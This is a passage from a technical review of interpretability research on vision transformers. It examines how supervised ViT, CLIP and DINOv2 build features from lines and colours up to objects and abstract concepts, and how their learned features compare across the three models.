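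Comparing where the two features are active would help decide between the explanations. If L3#419 and L4#70 respond at the same patches, L3#419 probably detects ground. If L3#419 responds on the main object and L4#70 around it, the conditional explanation is more likely.

### "Background" in CLIP's first layers

Some CLIP features seem to detect background in layers 0 to 2, before the network can have done much to locate an object. In the circuit for a photograph of a wall clock, the researchers describe L0#101, L0#157 and L1#236 as focusing on the clock's background. They say the same of L0#214 and L1#17 for a tennis ball, and of L0#210, L1#236 and L2#111 for an oscilloscope. The first part of the clock they mention is its numbers, which a layer 6 feature detects.

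These features may respond to plain patches rather than to backgrounds. If every pixel in a patch has the same colour, the patch embedding depends only on that colour. A plain wall therefore produces nearly the same embedding at every patch, apart from the position embeddings. A feature for pale, uniform patches would be active all around a clock on a white wall, and would look like a background detector. L1#236 appears in the circuits for both the clock and the oscilloscope, which fits a general property such as plainness, but a true background detector could also appear in both.

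The captions also describe where a feature is active in one photograph, which is a much weaker claim than the annotation rule makes.

The supervised ViT has similar features. In its circuit for a photograph of a switch, L2#253 and L3#439 respond to the areas beside the switch, and L2#13 and L3#1275 respond to the areas above and below it. These features are in slightly later layers, so attention has had more opportunity to bring in information about the switch, but they could still be responding only to plain patches and their position.

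### Pictures that would separate the explanations

In photographs, background is often plain and near the border, so a useful test picture would break both associations. One could place a smooth grey disc on a field of pebbles, making the object plain and the background textured. The table shows where three kinds of detector should respond.

| Detector for | Disc at the bottom | Disc at the top | No disc |
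|---|---|---|---|
| plain patches | the disc | the disc | nowhere |
| the bottom of the image | the bottom rows | the bottom rows | the bottom rows |
| everything except the object | the pebbles | the pebbles | everywhere or nowhere |

The last cell depends on how the background detector works. The detector responds everywhere if it marks any patch without an object, and nowhere if it works only when there is an object somewhere in the picture. A detector like L4#70, which may combine position and background, should respond only to pebbles in the bottom rows.

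A stricter test would keep one patch fixed and change the rest of the image. A grey patch would be part of a grey disc on pebbles in one image and, in the same position, part of a grey background around a pebbled disc in another. Its pixels and position embedding are identical in both, so any change in the feature's response at that patch must come from the other patches. Repeating this with several textures would show whether the response depends on whether the patch belongs to the object or the background, or just on the presence of pebbles nearby.

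### Features that respond everywhere except on the object

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, found features in DINOv2 that behave much like the conditional detector. They trained an autoencoder with 32,000 features on a Base-size DINOv2 with four registers, keeping about eight features active per token. For many ImageNet classes, one of the most important features for classification is active across the surroundings but not on the object. They call these "Elsewhere" concepts. For rabbits, foxes and cats, such a feature is among the three most important.

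To find out what these features depend on, Fel and colleagues covered random parts of each picture and ran the network again, 8,000 times per explanation. They scored each pixel by the feature's average activation in the runs where that pixel was visible:

score(i) = average of f(x ⊙ m) over masks m with m_i = 1

Here x is the picture, x ⊙ m is the masked picture and f is the feature's activation. Suppose half of the masks hide a rabbit, and an Elsewhere feature has an activation of 2 when the rabbit is visible and 0 when it is hidden. A pixel on the rabbit then scores 2, while a pixel far from it scores about 1. In the published examples, the highest scores were on the animal, although the feature was active around it. The activation also disappeared when the researchers removed the animal.

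The masking result is much better evidence of a true background detector than the circuits are. A detector for plain patches or the bottom of the image would not depend on a rabbit elsewhere in the picture. However, the masked pictures are unnatural, and masking shows only that the feature depends on the object, not how the network computes the feature.

Fel and colleagues interpret the features as a kind of negation, "not the object, but the object exists". They also mention a second possibility, that the network merely distributes evidence for the class over patches off the object. In that case, the autoencoder could explain why the features are missing on the object itself. If attention copies "there is a rabbit" to every patch, features for ears, fur and eyes may take up most of the eight or so features the autoencoder keeps for each patch on the rabbit, so it would drop the weaker copied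 signal there. Background patches have fewer competing features, so the autoencoder would keep the signal. Checking the feature's score on the rabbit before the cut-off would show whether the network suppresses it there or the autoencoder discards it.

### How background patches help to classify the object

The classifier in *Into the Rabbit Hull* is a linear layer that receives the average of all the patch tokens, together with the class token. Averaging discards location, so evidence for "rabbit" counts equally whether it comes from the rabbit or from the grass around it. Fel and colleagues measure a feature's importance for a class as

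importance = average activation × (d · w)

where d is the feature's direction and w is the list of the classifier's weights for that class.

For example, suppose a rabbit covers 64 of the 256 patches. A rabbit feature with an activation of 2 on those patches has an average of 0.5. An Elsewhere feature with an activation of 1 on the other 192 patches has an average of 0.75. If d · w is the same for both, the Elsewhere feature contributes more to the rabbit score. So background features can rank highly partly because backgrounds are large.

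This use of the background differs from using the scene itself as evidence for an object, such as a river for a gondola. If someone removed the gondola, a river feature would still be active, but an Elsewhere feature would not.

Fel and colleagues suggest that spreading the evidence makes classification more robust when something partly covers the object. That could help as long as enough of the object remains visible to activate the Elsewhere feature, which disappears when the object is completely hidden.

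In a blog post about the work, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) write that each ImageNet class tends to have two dominant features, one on the object and one everywhere else. In the paper, they claim only that this pattern occurs across many classes.

These results also give reason to doubt names based on where a feature is active. L4#70 could carry information about an object even if all its strongest patches show floor or grass. Masking parts of the picture, as in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, would test whether L4#70 and CLIP's early "background" features carry such information.

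### High-norm tokens in plain background patches

Large vision transformers also use some background patches for a purpose unrelated to detecting background. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found that a few patch tokens have a norm (vector length) about ten times that of the others. In the largest DINOv2 model, these made up 2.37% of tokens. They began to stand out around layer 15 of 40, and appeared only after a third of training.

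These tokens tend to appear at patches that closely resemble their four neighbours, such as those in a stretch of sky or wall. Darcet and colleagues trained linear models on single tokens of each kind to see what the tokens contain.

| Test | Ordinary token | High-norm token |
|---|---|---|
| position of the patch | 41.7% correct | 22.8% correct |
| pixels of the patch | error of 18.38 | error of 25.23 |
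| ImageNet class | 65.8% correct | 69.0% correct |
| type of aircraft | 17.1% correct | 79.1% correct |
| type of car | 10.8% correct | 85.2% correct |

High-norm tokens contain less information about their own patch than other tokens do and, on some datasets, far more about the whole image. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the network learns to recognise redundant patches and reuses their tokens to store global information. This loses little local information because the neighbouring patches contain nearly the same pixels.

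The difference on ImageNet is small because ordinary tokens also give high accuracy there. A classifier given a single random patch token picks the correct class out of 1,000 about two thirds of the time. Much information about the object must therefore reach patches outside it, which makes Elsewhere features less surprising.

The researchers fixed this by adding registers, extra tokens that the network can use for this purpose instead. The high-norm patch tokens disappeared in models trained with registers. One register was enough to remove the visible artifacts, but the researchers used four. In a Large DINOv2 model, registers raised the score for labelling every pixel from 46.6 to 47.9.

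Later work showed that the network needs the stored information but not the background patches. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, traced the high norms in OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 to fewer than ten MLP neurons. When they copied these neurons' highest activations to a patch of their choice and set the neurons to zero everywhere else, the high-norm token moved to that patch. They could also move it to an extra token outside the image without retraining. Doing so left OpenCLIP's ImageNet accuracy unchanged at 71.3%, whereas switching the neurons off lowered it by about 20%.

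Registers don't absorb all global information. The model in *Into the Rabbit Hull* has four registers, yet its background patches still contain Elsewhere features. In their blog post, Fel and colleagues report hundreds of features that are active only on registers. Most of these respond to properties of the whole image, such as lighting, motion blur and artistic style. *VGGT-Ω* (2026) uses registers to pass information between images in a sequence, and keeps them for later tasks instead of discarding them.

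The share of tokens that count as high-norm depends on the definition. Darcet and colleagues set a threshold between two clearly separate groups of norms. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) instead counts the top 2% of norms in each model as outliers, so every model has some, even if its norms form a single group.

High-norm tokens are unlikely to explain the features above, although a feature that responds to them could easily look like a background detector, because its strongest patches would show plain walls and sky. DINOv2's high-norm tokens appeared only in the Large size and above, and the model with L4#1203 is Base size and has registers. The CLIP model has no registers, but Jiang and colleagues found that high norms first appear after the MLP of layer 6 in OpenCLIP. If the original CLIP behaves similarly, L4#70 and the features at layers 0 to 2 come too early to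 be responding to high-norm tokens.

Background features in CLIP's later layers are more doubtful because they may respond to information stored in high-norm tokens rather than to the background. Researchers could test this by moving those tokens to other patches and checking whether the features move with them.

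## From shapes and colours to objects

A detector for green or for round shapes helps a classifier only if later layers use it to recognise something. Tracing a circuit backwards from the class score for an apple, a ball or a goose shows which simple features contribute to that score. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* includes several such circuits for each of its three models, each for a single photograph.

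### An apple in the supervised ViT

The Granny Smith, a green apple, is one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. In the supervised ViT's circuit for a photograph of a Granny Smith, the most important features at layers 0 to 5 mostly respond to green. Detectors for round shapes appear at layer 6, and features for round fruit by layer 8. A feature at layer 9 responds only to Granny Smiths. It stays in the circuit until the final layer, where it contributes heavily to the class score.

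The researchers interpret the layer-9 feature as a combination of colour and shape. But their description mentions green only up to layer 5, so it's unclear how the colour reaches layer 9. It may be carried by the error term, which they say plays a significant role between layers 8 and 9. If so, the named features only partly explain the step that produces the apple feature. Recolouring the apple red would be a simple test of their interpretation. The Granny Smith feature should weaken while the round-fruit features stay active.

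The same model's circuit for a tabby cat is a clearer example of parts combining into a whole. At layer 8, a whisker feature (L8#2319) and an eye feature (L8#1156) contribute to a cat face feature (L9#2381). The face feature then combines with features for stripes and fur to produce a tabby feature (L10#404). InceptionV1 builds its dog head detector in much the same way.

### A ball in CLIP and an eye in DINOv2

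CLIP's circuit for a tennis ball depends more on the outline. L4#703 responds to the edges on both sides of the ball and L4#1406 to its lower edge. They lead to L5#540, a feature for round objects. The circuit then has features for balls at layers 7 and 8, and at layer 9 it includes L9#957, which responds to the ball's stripes.

Two side edges and a lower edge are parts of a circle, so the model seems to be assembling the circle from its parts. As with the curve circuits, though, the links don't show whether the edges have to be in the right places. The labels are also uncertain. The researchers call L6#0, which comes between the round object and the ball, a feature for multiple round objects. That is an odd step towards recognising one ball, so the name may fit the feature's strongest examples better than this photograph.

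In DINOv2's circuit for a goose, L3#1268 responds to the left side of the bird's eye and L3#1171 to the right side. Both feed into L4#316, which responds to animal eyes in general. Features for the neck and cheek appear at layer 7, and for the body and beak at layer 8.

DINOv2's circuit for a hare includes both L3#1268 and L4#316. Finding them in circuits for both a bird and a mammal supports the name "animal eye". However, the researchers don't mention L3#1171 when they discuss the hare, and they describe L3#1268 as responding to the eye as a texture or a distinct shape. If L3#1268 can respond to a whole eye, L4#316 may be largely the same feature one layer later, and the two halves of the goose's eye would be weaker evidence that the model assembles an eye from parts than they seem.

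### Carried forward or newly built

Each layer has its own dictionary, so a direction that persists in the residual stream gets a new feature number at every layer. The six layers of green in the apple circuit could therefore be mostly one green feature under six numbers. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) describes the same problem in transcoders, where training one for each layer tends to find the same feature repeatedly and gives the graph several nodes for what is conceptually one computation.

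To separate the two cases, the researchers compared the decoder directions of features in the Granny Smith circuit. For each feature, the one with the most similar direction in the next layer was always in the circuit. The strongest links also joined the most similar features, except between layers 0 and 1, 3 and 4, and 8 and 9. The circuit has eleven layers, so in seven of the ten steps between them, the strongest links probably carry existing features forward.

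The researchers attribute two of the three exceptions to the error term. The third, between layers 3 and 4, is their main numerical evidence that features combine. L3#1283 and L3#1438 link to L4#58 about equally strongly. Their individual directions have cosine similarities of 0.44 and 0.48 with the direction of L4#58, and their combined direction has a similarity of 0.62.

The increase from 0.48 to 0.62 is weaker evidence than it appears. If two directions of equal length have cosines a and b with a third, and c with each other, the cosine of their sum with the third is

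(a + b) / √(2 + 2c)

With a = 0.44 and b = 0.48, a result of 0.62 implies that c is about 0.10. The two layer-3 features are therefore nearly perpendicular and unlikely to be two copies of one feature. But their sum would be closer to L4#58 than either feature alone for any c below about 0.84, so the increase follows from geometry, whether or not the network combines them.

The layer-3 feature most similar to L4#58 has a cosine of 0.68 with it, compared with 0.62 for the pair. Squaring these cosines gives the share of L4#58's squared length that each accounts for, which is 46% for the single feature and 38% for the pair. The researchers take the closeness of the two cosines as a sign that the pair jointly builds L4#58, but they don't say whether the more similar feature was active in the photograph. Their explanation is much more plausible if it was inactive, because otherwise L4#58 could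 be mostly that feature carried forward.

Similar directions also can't show whether a later feature needs both inputs. Suppose two features u and v are each 0 or 1, and a later feature computes max(0, u + v − t). With t = 0 it responds to either input, and with t = 1 it responds only to both together. The directions are the same in both cases. To find out which case applies to L4#58, researchers could remove L3#1283 and L3#1438 separately and then together.

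Layer 4 may also be the wrong place to look for colour and shape joining, since most of the important features there still respond to green. *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (2024) compared the 100 simplest and 100 most complex features in a network with residual connections. The network passed the simple features on with little change once it had computed them, but built the complex ones gradually over many layers. It is therefore unsurprising that green features persist across layers, and the finding suggests that late features, such as the cat's face, would be better candidates for the direction test.

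### Removing a misleading feature

Classifiers often learn to rely on things that merely accompany an object. Freight cars in ImageNet often have graffiti, and the supervised ViT uses graffiti as evidence for a freight car. In the circuit for one such photograph, the freight car feature L10#1534 receives input from features for graffiti (L9#2371), a container (L9#2729) and wheels (L9#553).

The researchers chose seven classes that earlier work had found to have this problem. For each class, they traced a circuit with three features per layer on a single photograph, picked out the misleading feature by hand and removed it from the model. All seven features were at layer 9:

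| Class | Feature removed |
|---|---|
| hummingbird | bird feeder |
| freight car | graffiti |
| koala | eucalyptus |
| fireboat | water jet |
| hard disc | label |
| gondola | house or river |
| racket | tennis court or player |

They then tested whether the model could tell photographs of the object from photographs that contained only the misleading thing. They measured this with AUC, the chance that a random photograph of the object gets a higher class score than a random misleading one. They also compared the results with those of SpuFix, an existing method that analyses all the training images for a class.

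| Model | Accuracy on ImageNet | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|
| original | 0.849 | 0.854 |
| one feature removed per class | 0.848 | 0.904 |
| SpuFix | 0.848 | 0.917 |

The model ranked 14.6% of these pairs in the wrong order, and removing the features reduced this to 9.6%. One photograph per class was enough for about four fifths of SpuFix's improvement.

This is some of the best evidence that the circuits identify features the network uses, because the researchers intervened on the features directly and the effect carried over to photographs they hadn't traced. A general drop in the class score wouldn't raise the AUC, because the score has to fall more for the misleading photographs than for the real ones.

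The result is weaker evidence that the method could find an unknown problem, because the researchers knew which classes had misleading features before they looked. They also give no results for removing other features from the same circuits, such as the container. Overall accuracy doesn't show whether the seven classes were harmed, because they make up only 0.7% of ImageNet's classes. If accuracy fell by 10 percentage points in all seven, overall accuracy would fall by only 0.07 points.

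The result also suggests that the parts of an object add up, so that enough of one can compensate for the absence of others. If the freight car feature needed graffiti, a container and wheels together, a wall covered in graffiti wouldn't activate it and mislead the model.

### From objects to abstract ideas

Abstract concepts such as anger have no shape or colour of their own, but an icon can suggest anger with a flame and a scowling face. In *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) traced how an open reproduction of CLIP and a Base-size DINOv2 get from such icons to abstract concepts. They collected 269,610 icons for 1,355 concepts and traced circuits for 3,000 of the icons.

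Their circuits consist of features from transcoders, which imitate the MLPs. Each layer has 49,152 features, of which 1,024 are active per token. When the researchers replaced all twelve of CLIP's MLPs with transcoders, its accuracy on the icons fell only from 74.3% to 72.9%. Chatzoudis and colleagues saw a much larger drop in a CLIP model of the same size, but their features were far sparser, with only 128 active per token, and they tested on photographs.

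A link from feature s to a later feature t has the weight

a_s × (d_s · e_t)

Here a_s is the activation of s, d_s is the direction it adds to the residual stream, and e_t is the direction that activates t. The second factor is the same for every image. The formula approximates layer normalisation as simple scaling and takes the set of active features as given. The researchers average activations over the patches, so these circuits also lose information about how the parts are arranged.

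To measure how much each feature contributes to a concept's score, Ding and colleagues assign the score a credit of 1 and pass it backwards along the positive links, in proportion to their weights. They call the credit that reaches each feature its MassFlow. In an invented example, the score for "angry" has a link of weight 3 from a fire feature and one of weight 1 from a red feature, so these get credits of 0.75 and 0.25. The fire feature has a link of weight 2 from the red feature and one of weight 1 from an orange feature, so it passes 0.5 to the red feature and 0.25 to the orange one. This brings the red feature's total to 0.75, the same as the fire feature's.

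In CLIP, MassFlow peaks at layers 0–1 and 4–5 and falls sharply after layer 6. This drop doesn't mean that late features are unimportant. As the example shows, MassFlow gives early features credit that it has already given to later ones, so the total can exceed 1.

### Which kinds of feature come first

To name the features, Ding and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5-nano, list words describing each icon. They matched each feature with the words whose presence best predicted its activation, leaving out words that didn't apply to the icon being traced. They then sorted the words into four types: perceptual (such as colours and shapes), object, abstract and text.

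Perceptual features receive the most credit in every layer. The shares of the other three types grow gradually with depth, so no sharp boundary separates a layer of shapes from a layer of objects. Some paths through the circuits stay perceptual all the way to the concept, while others depend mainly on objects. The features along a path don't always get steadily closer in meaning to the concept, since on some paths the similarity peaks early and on others it dips and recovers.

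The order from shapes to objects to ideas is therefore an average tendency that many individual paths don't follow. It also depends on labels that could be wrong. For example, a detector for the colour orange would be active on most icons with flames, so it could be labelled "fire" and counted as an object feature. When a majority of human annotators settled on one type, it matched the assigned type 84.6% of the time. But the annotators judged how a word applied to the icon and didn't test what the feature responded to.

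In another check, annotators judged whether the words on high-credit paths had a specific connection to the concept, as fire does to anger. They found a connection for 74.6% of the real pairs on which a majority agreed, compared with 22.9% of mismatched pairs. The circuits seem to pass through relevant intermediate features, even if some of the features' names are wrong.

### Written words as a shortcut

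When an icon is mostly the concept's written name, CLIP uses a different route, from perceptual features to text features to the concept. One path for the word "bang" goes from "black" and "stroke" through "cartoon" and "bright" to "font". This is consistent with the attacks in which a written word makes CLIP misclassify a photograph.

In DINOv2, text features play a much smaller part in the same icons. Ding and colleagues attribute this to its training on images without captions, which does little to link written words with their meanings. DINOv2 can still detect writing. In the residual replacement study, its circuit for a weighing scale has separate features for the logo and the numbers on the dial.

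CLIP can score an icon against the concept's name, but DINOv2 has no text encoder, so the researchers had to construct a target for it, which complicates the comparison. One version used the average embedding of a concept's other icons. If that average included all of them, most of the icons behind it contained no text, and the target would favour pictorial features regardless of how well DINOv2 could process writing. The second version, built from the outputs of features associated with the concept, also gave little text. The weak text route therefore doesn't depend on one choice of target, although neither target matches CLIP's.

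### Disturbing the circuits

Ding and colleagues also tested the CLIP circuits by adding random noise to the features on the paths with the most flow. When the noise level was 3 and the noised paths covered half of the MassFlow, the loss (the negative logarithm of the correct concept's probability) rose by more than 2, so the probability fell to less than a seventh of its original value.

At a noise level of 4, the researchers compared the circuits with equal numbers of random features from outside them:

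| Noise added to | Rise in loss | Remaining probability |
|---|---|---|
| circuit features, 10% of MassFlow | 1.45 | 23% |
| circuit features, 90% of MassFlow | 3.40 | 3% |
| random outside features | at most 0.0058 | at least 99.4% |

The difference is very large, but the two groups were matched only in number of features. About 95% of all features are inactive on a typical icon, so most of the random ones probably were too. Adding noise to equally active features outside the circuit would be a fairer comparison.

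In a second experiment, the researchers started with only the circuit intact and gradually restored the features outside it, beginning with the most active. The circuit alone did no better than a random one of the same size. With 3% of the outside features restored, the model recovered 50% of the concept's score, and with 4% it recovered 98%. The control conditions recovered only 22% to 24% at that point. When the researchers kept random features intact instead of the circuit, the score stayed low even after they restored all the outside features.

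The circuit is evidently necessary but far from a complete explanation. A circuit has about 162 features on average, while 4% of the model's 589,824 features is roughly 23,600. If the percentages refer to all features outside the circuit, the researchers had to restore most of the features active on a typical icon before the score recovered.

### Do simple features form first in training?

The order in which features appear across a finished network's layers need not match the order in which the network learned them. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), convolutional networks learned to classify images by colour, texture and shape at the same time. Colour was the easiest to learn and shape the slowest. *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* also found that complex features tend to emerge later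 in training.

The evidence is less direct for vision transformers. *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (Järve, Khajuria and colleagues, 2026) studies a small supervised ViT trained on ImageNet for 300 epochs (passes through the data). It uses sparse autoencoders, trained on the class token at different layers and stages of the ViT's training, to count how many features respond mainly to one class.

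| Epoch | Active features | Class-specific | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 825 | 70 | 8% |
| 100 | 959 | 259 | 27% |
| 200 | 1,308 | 401 | 31% |
| 300 | 1,406 | 461 | 33% |

The share of class-specific features clearly rises, mostly in the first 100 epochs. This fits the idea that simple features form first but doesn't establish it. The features that weren't class-specific after one epoch could have been detectors for colours and lines, or mixtures that the network had not yet separated. The class token is also a poor place to look for local detectors, which are more likely to be in the patch tokens.

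The study also found that features in the deeper layers settled sooner than those in the early layers. When a feature moved during training, it usually moved to an earlier layer, by about 2.5 layers on average where the movement was strongest. A feature that the finished network computes at layer 3 may therefore have first appeared at layer 5. These results complicate the idea that the network finishes its early layers and then builds on them. Järve and colleagues trained only one kind of supervised model, so it is unknown whether CLIP and DINOv2 develop in the same way.

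## What supervised training, CLIP and DINOv2 share and where they differ

The supervised ViT learned from labeled images, CLIP from captioned images, and DINOv2 from images alone. Even so, *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* reports largely the same kinds of features at similar depths in all three.

### The same categories in a similar order

In the supervised ViT, colour and line features are typical of the early layers, and object features become more common later. The researchers charted the shares of their eleven feature categories for all three models. They describe the patterns in DINOv2 and CLIP as similar to the supervised ViT's, but don't measure the similarity.

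A sample of 200 annotated features per layer is small enough to hide moderate differences between models. If 10% of a layer's features detect lines, the share in a random sample of 200 has a standard error of √(0.1 × 0.9 / 200), or about 2 percentage points. Two models' shares would have to differ by about 6 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

The categories are also broad. Features for a dog's nose and for the sky both count as object features, so two models could have the same proportion of object features without having any in common.

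The researchers also compared circuits for pairs of photographs. In each layer, they took the 100 most important features for each photograph and computed the Dice score of the two sets, A and B:

Dice = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

They then subtracted the score expected for random sets. For example, if two sets of 100 features share 40, their Dice score is 0.40. Two random sets of 100 from a dictionary of 3,072 would share about 3.3 features on average, for a score of about 0.03, so the adjusted score is about 0.37.

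In all three models, the score for two photographs of the same class rises in the later layers, while the score for photographs of different classes stays low. This similar behavior doesn't show that the models share any features. Each score compares two photographs within one model, because feature numbers in different models are unrelated.

Part of the rise may also come from how the method traces circuits. It starts from the goose score for two photographs of geese, but from two different scores for a goose and a hare, and the last layers are closest to that starting point. Tracing the goose score in both the goose and hare photographs would show how much of the difference comes from the pictures themselves.

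### The convergence hypothesis

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues proposed that different networks learn analogous features and connect them in analogous circuits. Researchers usually call this the universality hypothesis. The claim about circuits is stronger than the claim about features, since two networks could both have a curve detector but build it differently.

There is good evidence that the simplest features recur across models. Curve detectors appear in InceptionV1 and in all three transformers, and Mohan and colleagues found features with a preferred angle in every family of transformer they tested. Some attention heads recur too. In *I Walk the Line* (2026), Tartaglini and Lepori found continuity heads in all seven transformers.

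There is less evidence for shared circuits. The main evidence is the curve circuits, which combine lines at different angles in all three transformers, as they do in InceptionV1. The residual replacement study concludes only that convolutional networks and transformers "may share similar mechanisms".

There is also evidence that the models differ. Position plays a larger part in DINOv2's attention than in the supervised ViT's, and CLIP recognises some concepts through written words, which DINOv2 hardly uses. These differences are compatible with limited convergence, in which networks learn similar features for lines and curves but differ in the features that only some training methods reward.

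We would also expect these networks to agree on lines and curves without any deep tendency to converge, because they all learned from photographs, which are full of lines and curves. The three transformers also have nearly the same architecture, so their results are far from independent. Agreement on less obvious features, or between networks that learned from very different images, would be stronger evidence of convergence.

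### What the published circuits can support

The study publishes six circuits that each explain an internal feature, with one curve circuit and one position circuit for each model. The researchers chose which features to trace and don't report faithfulness scores for these circuits.

One success per model is weak evidence of how common such circuits are. If only 5% of a model's curve detectors were built from lines, a random pick would still find one of them one time in twenty. Ten random picks would all succeed less than one time in twenty unless at least 74% of the model's curve detectors were built this way.

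The position circuits don't allow a direct comparison, because each explains a different kind of feature:

| Model | Feature | What it responds to |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT | L3#509 | left side of an object |
| DINOv2 | L4#1203 | background at the top and bottom |
| CLIP | L4#70 | background at the bottom |

All three models use earlier position detectors, but the supervised ViT may also have detectors for background at the bottom of the image, and DINOv2 may have detectors for the left side of an object. To find out whether the models build such features the same way, researchers would have to trace the same kind of feature in each, preferably on the same photograph.

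The circuits for class scores have a similar problem, since no class appears in the examples for more than one model. The supervised ViT's examples include a teapot, a street sign and a tabby cat. DINOv2's are a typewriter keyboard, a scale, a hare and a goose, and CLIP's are a mobile phone, a tennis ball, a wall clock and an oscilloscope. CLIP's circuits lack the features for animal eyes found in DINOv2's, but CLIP's photographs show no animals.

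There is no mobile phone circuit for DINOv2 to compare with CLIP's, so one could easily mistake the choice of photograph for an effect of training. CLIP's circuit goes from a uniform blue (L3#1379) to a keypad (L6#688) and a device with buttons (L7#518), then to a device that displays the time (L8#520) and a communication device (L9#1163). The last two names describe what a device is for, and captions seem a likely source of that knowledge, though L8#520 might simply detect digits on a screen.

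### Why circuits explain the supervised ViT best

The extracted circuits are more faithful for the supervised ViT (94.1%) than for DINOv2 (85.1%) or CLIP (82.3%). These gaps depend partly on the method, so they don't establish that supervised training produces simpler circuits. Correcting the gradients, which changes neither network, reduces the supervised ViT's lead over CLIP from 22 percentage points to 12. Its lead over DINOv2 only falls from 10 points to 9, so noisy gradients are a less likely explanation for that gap.

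Causality, which measures how strongly a circuit's earlier features affect its later ones, differs by at most one percentage point across the three models. The connections inside the circuits therefore seem about equally strong, so the gap in faithfulness could plausibly come from the final step, from features to a class score.

The supervised ViT has a classifier trained along with the rest of the network. DINOv2 has none, so researchers have to add one, typically a linear layer trained on its output tokens. For CLIP, they can add a classifier or compare the image with captions made from the class names. The study doesn't specify how class scores were computed for DINOv2 or CLIP.

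This choice affects what an account of the circuit has to explain. A classifier that averages the patch tokens gives patch features a direct route to the score. If the classifier uses only the class token, a patch feature affects the score only if attention carries its information to that token. CLIP's caption scores are cosine similarities, so computing them involves dividing by the length of the image vector. Like the division in layer normalisation, this can distort gradients.

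The autoencoders may also contribute to the differences between the models. They all left less than 15% of the variance unexplained, but the researchers chose the dictionary size and the number of active features separately for each layer of each model. The information the dictionaries miss may also affect the class score more in one model than in another.

### Differences besides the training objective

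Several other differences could affect any comparison between the three models:

| | Supervised ViT | CLIP | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch width | 16 pixels | 16 pixels | 14 pixels |
| Registers | no | no | yes |
| Training images | labelled photographs | 400 million captioned images | 142 million selected images |
| Larger teacher network | no | no | yes |
| Class scores | own classifier | captions or an added classifier | added classifier |

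Patch size can change how a feature looks to an annotator. An arc with a radius of 10 pixels departs from a straight line by up to 4 pixels across a 16-pixel patch, but only 2.9 across a 14-pixel patch. The same button rim therefore looks flatter in DINOv2's 14-pixel patches, and an annotator is more likely to label a feature that responds to it "line" than "curve".

Patch size may also affect the layer at which a feature appears. Tartaglini and Lepori found some continuity heads in later layers in the CLIP model with 32-pixel patches than in the CLIP model with 16-pixel patches, although both had the same training objective.

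The models' training images differ in content as well as number. The study doesn't specify which version of the supervised ViT it used, citing only Dosovitskiy and colleagues, who trained on collections of between 1.3 million and 300 million images. All the autoencoders were trained on ImageNet photographs, which suit a network that classifies ImageNet but may poorly represent what CLIP and DINOv2 learned from other pictures.

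The study has only one model per training objective, so no analysis of these three networks can separate the objective's effect from those of their other differences. If DINOv2 behaves differently from the other two, the cause could be its objective, smaller patches, registers, training images or teacher. CLIP and the supervised ViT are easier to compare because they have the same patch size and no registers, but they learned from different images, and the study may have obtained their class scores in different ways.

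### One dictionary for several models

When two models have separate dictionaries, features labeled "curve" in both may not respond to the same patches. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) trained a single dictionary for DINOv2, a supervised ViT and SigLIP. SigLIP learns from captioned images, as CLIP does, but with a different loss.

Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all three use the same list of features. A training step picks one model i at random, encodes its tokens, and tries to reconstruct the tokens of every model j:

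z = TopK(W_i(a_i − b_i))

loss = Σ_j ‖a_j − z D_j‖

Here a_i is model i's token for a patch, W_i and b_i are its encoder's parameters, and D_j holds model j's feature directions. Suppose DINOv2's encoder gives feature 5 a strength of 2. Each decoder then adds 2 times its own direction for feature 5 to its reconstruction, and the loss is low only if the reconstructions closely match all three models' tokens for that patch. Feature 5 therefore comes to represent the same thing in every model, or at least things that tend to occur together.

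Thasarathan and colleagues removed some confounds by resizing DINOv2's token grid to match 16-pixel patches and leaving out the class tokens, because SigLIP doesn't have one. They trained a dictionary of 6,144 features on the models' final-layer activations for ImageNet photographs.

The shared dictionary explained 77% of the variance in DINOv2's activations, 61% in SigLIP's and 59% in the supervised ViT's. Separate autoencoders averaged about 80% for DINOv2 and 70% for each of the others. Using one model's features to reconstruct another's tokens also worked better than always predicting the average token. This shows that the models have some information in common, although that baseline is easy to beat.

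### How many features are shared

To measure how evenly a feature is active across the models, Thasarathan and colleagues computed its firing entropy:

FE = −(1 / log 3) Σ_i p_i log p_i

Here p_i is model i's share of all the times the feature was active. A feature that is active equally often in all three models scores 1. A feature that is active equally often in two models and never in the third scores log 2 / log 3, or 0.63. More than 1,000 of the 6,144 features were at the peak near 1. A second group clustered around 0.6, and few features were specific to one model.

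A feature could be active equally often in all three models but never on the same patch, so equal frequency doesn't show that the models agree. The researchers therefore also counted the patches where a feature was active in all three models, and divided this by the number where it was active in a given model. For roughly the 100 most important features, this proportion was between 50% and 80%. Over a wider set of features, it was 34% for SigLIP, 33% for the supervised ViT and 27% for DINOv2.

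These proportions suggest that SigLIP and the supervised ViT share more with each other than with DINOv2, but they can't establish it. Each proportion takes the number of patches where all three models agree on a feature and divides it by the number where the feature is active in one model. If all three agree on 30 patches, and the feature is active on 120 patches in DINOv2 and 90 in the supervised ViT, the proportions are 25% and 33%. DINOv2's is lower only because the feature is active on more patches in that model. Counting the patches where each pair of models agrees would answer the question directly.

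The researchers also report that the most important features are the most widely shared. Among features active in all three models on at least 1,000 patches, the number of such patches had a correlation of 0.89 with importance. But they define importance using a feature's average activation. Both this average and the number of shared patches rise with how often the feature is active, so some of the correlation is built into the measures. Comparing importance with the proportion of shared patches would be a fairer test.

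Many features in the shared dictionary have no close match in a separately trained one. The share with a match above 0.5 cosine similarity was 38% for the supervised ViT, 26% for DINOv2 and 23% for SigLIP. Thasarathan and colleagues take this as a sign that joint training finds features that separate training misses. But autoencoders trained separately on the same model also learn partly different features, so without a second separate run for comparison, it is unclear how much of the mismatch comes from joint training.

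### Features found in only one model

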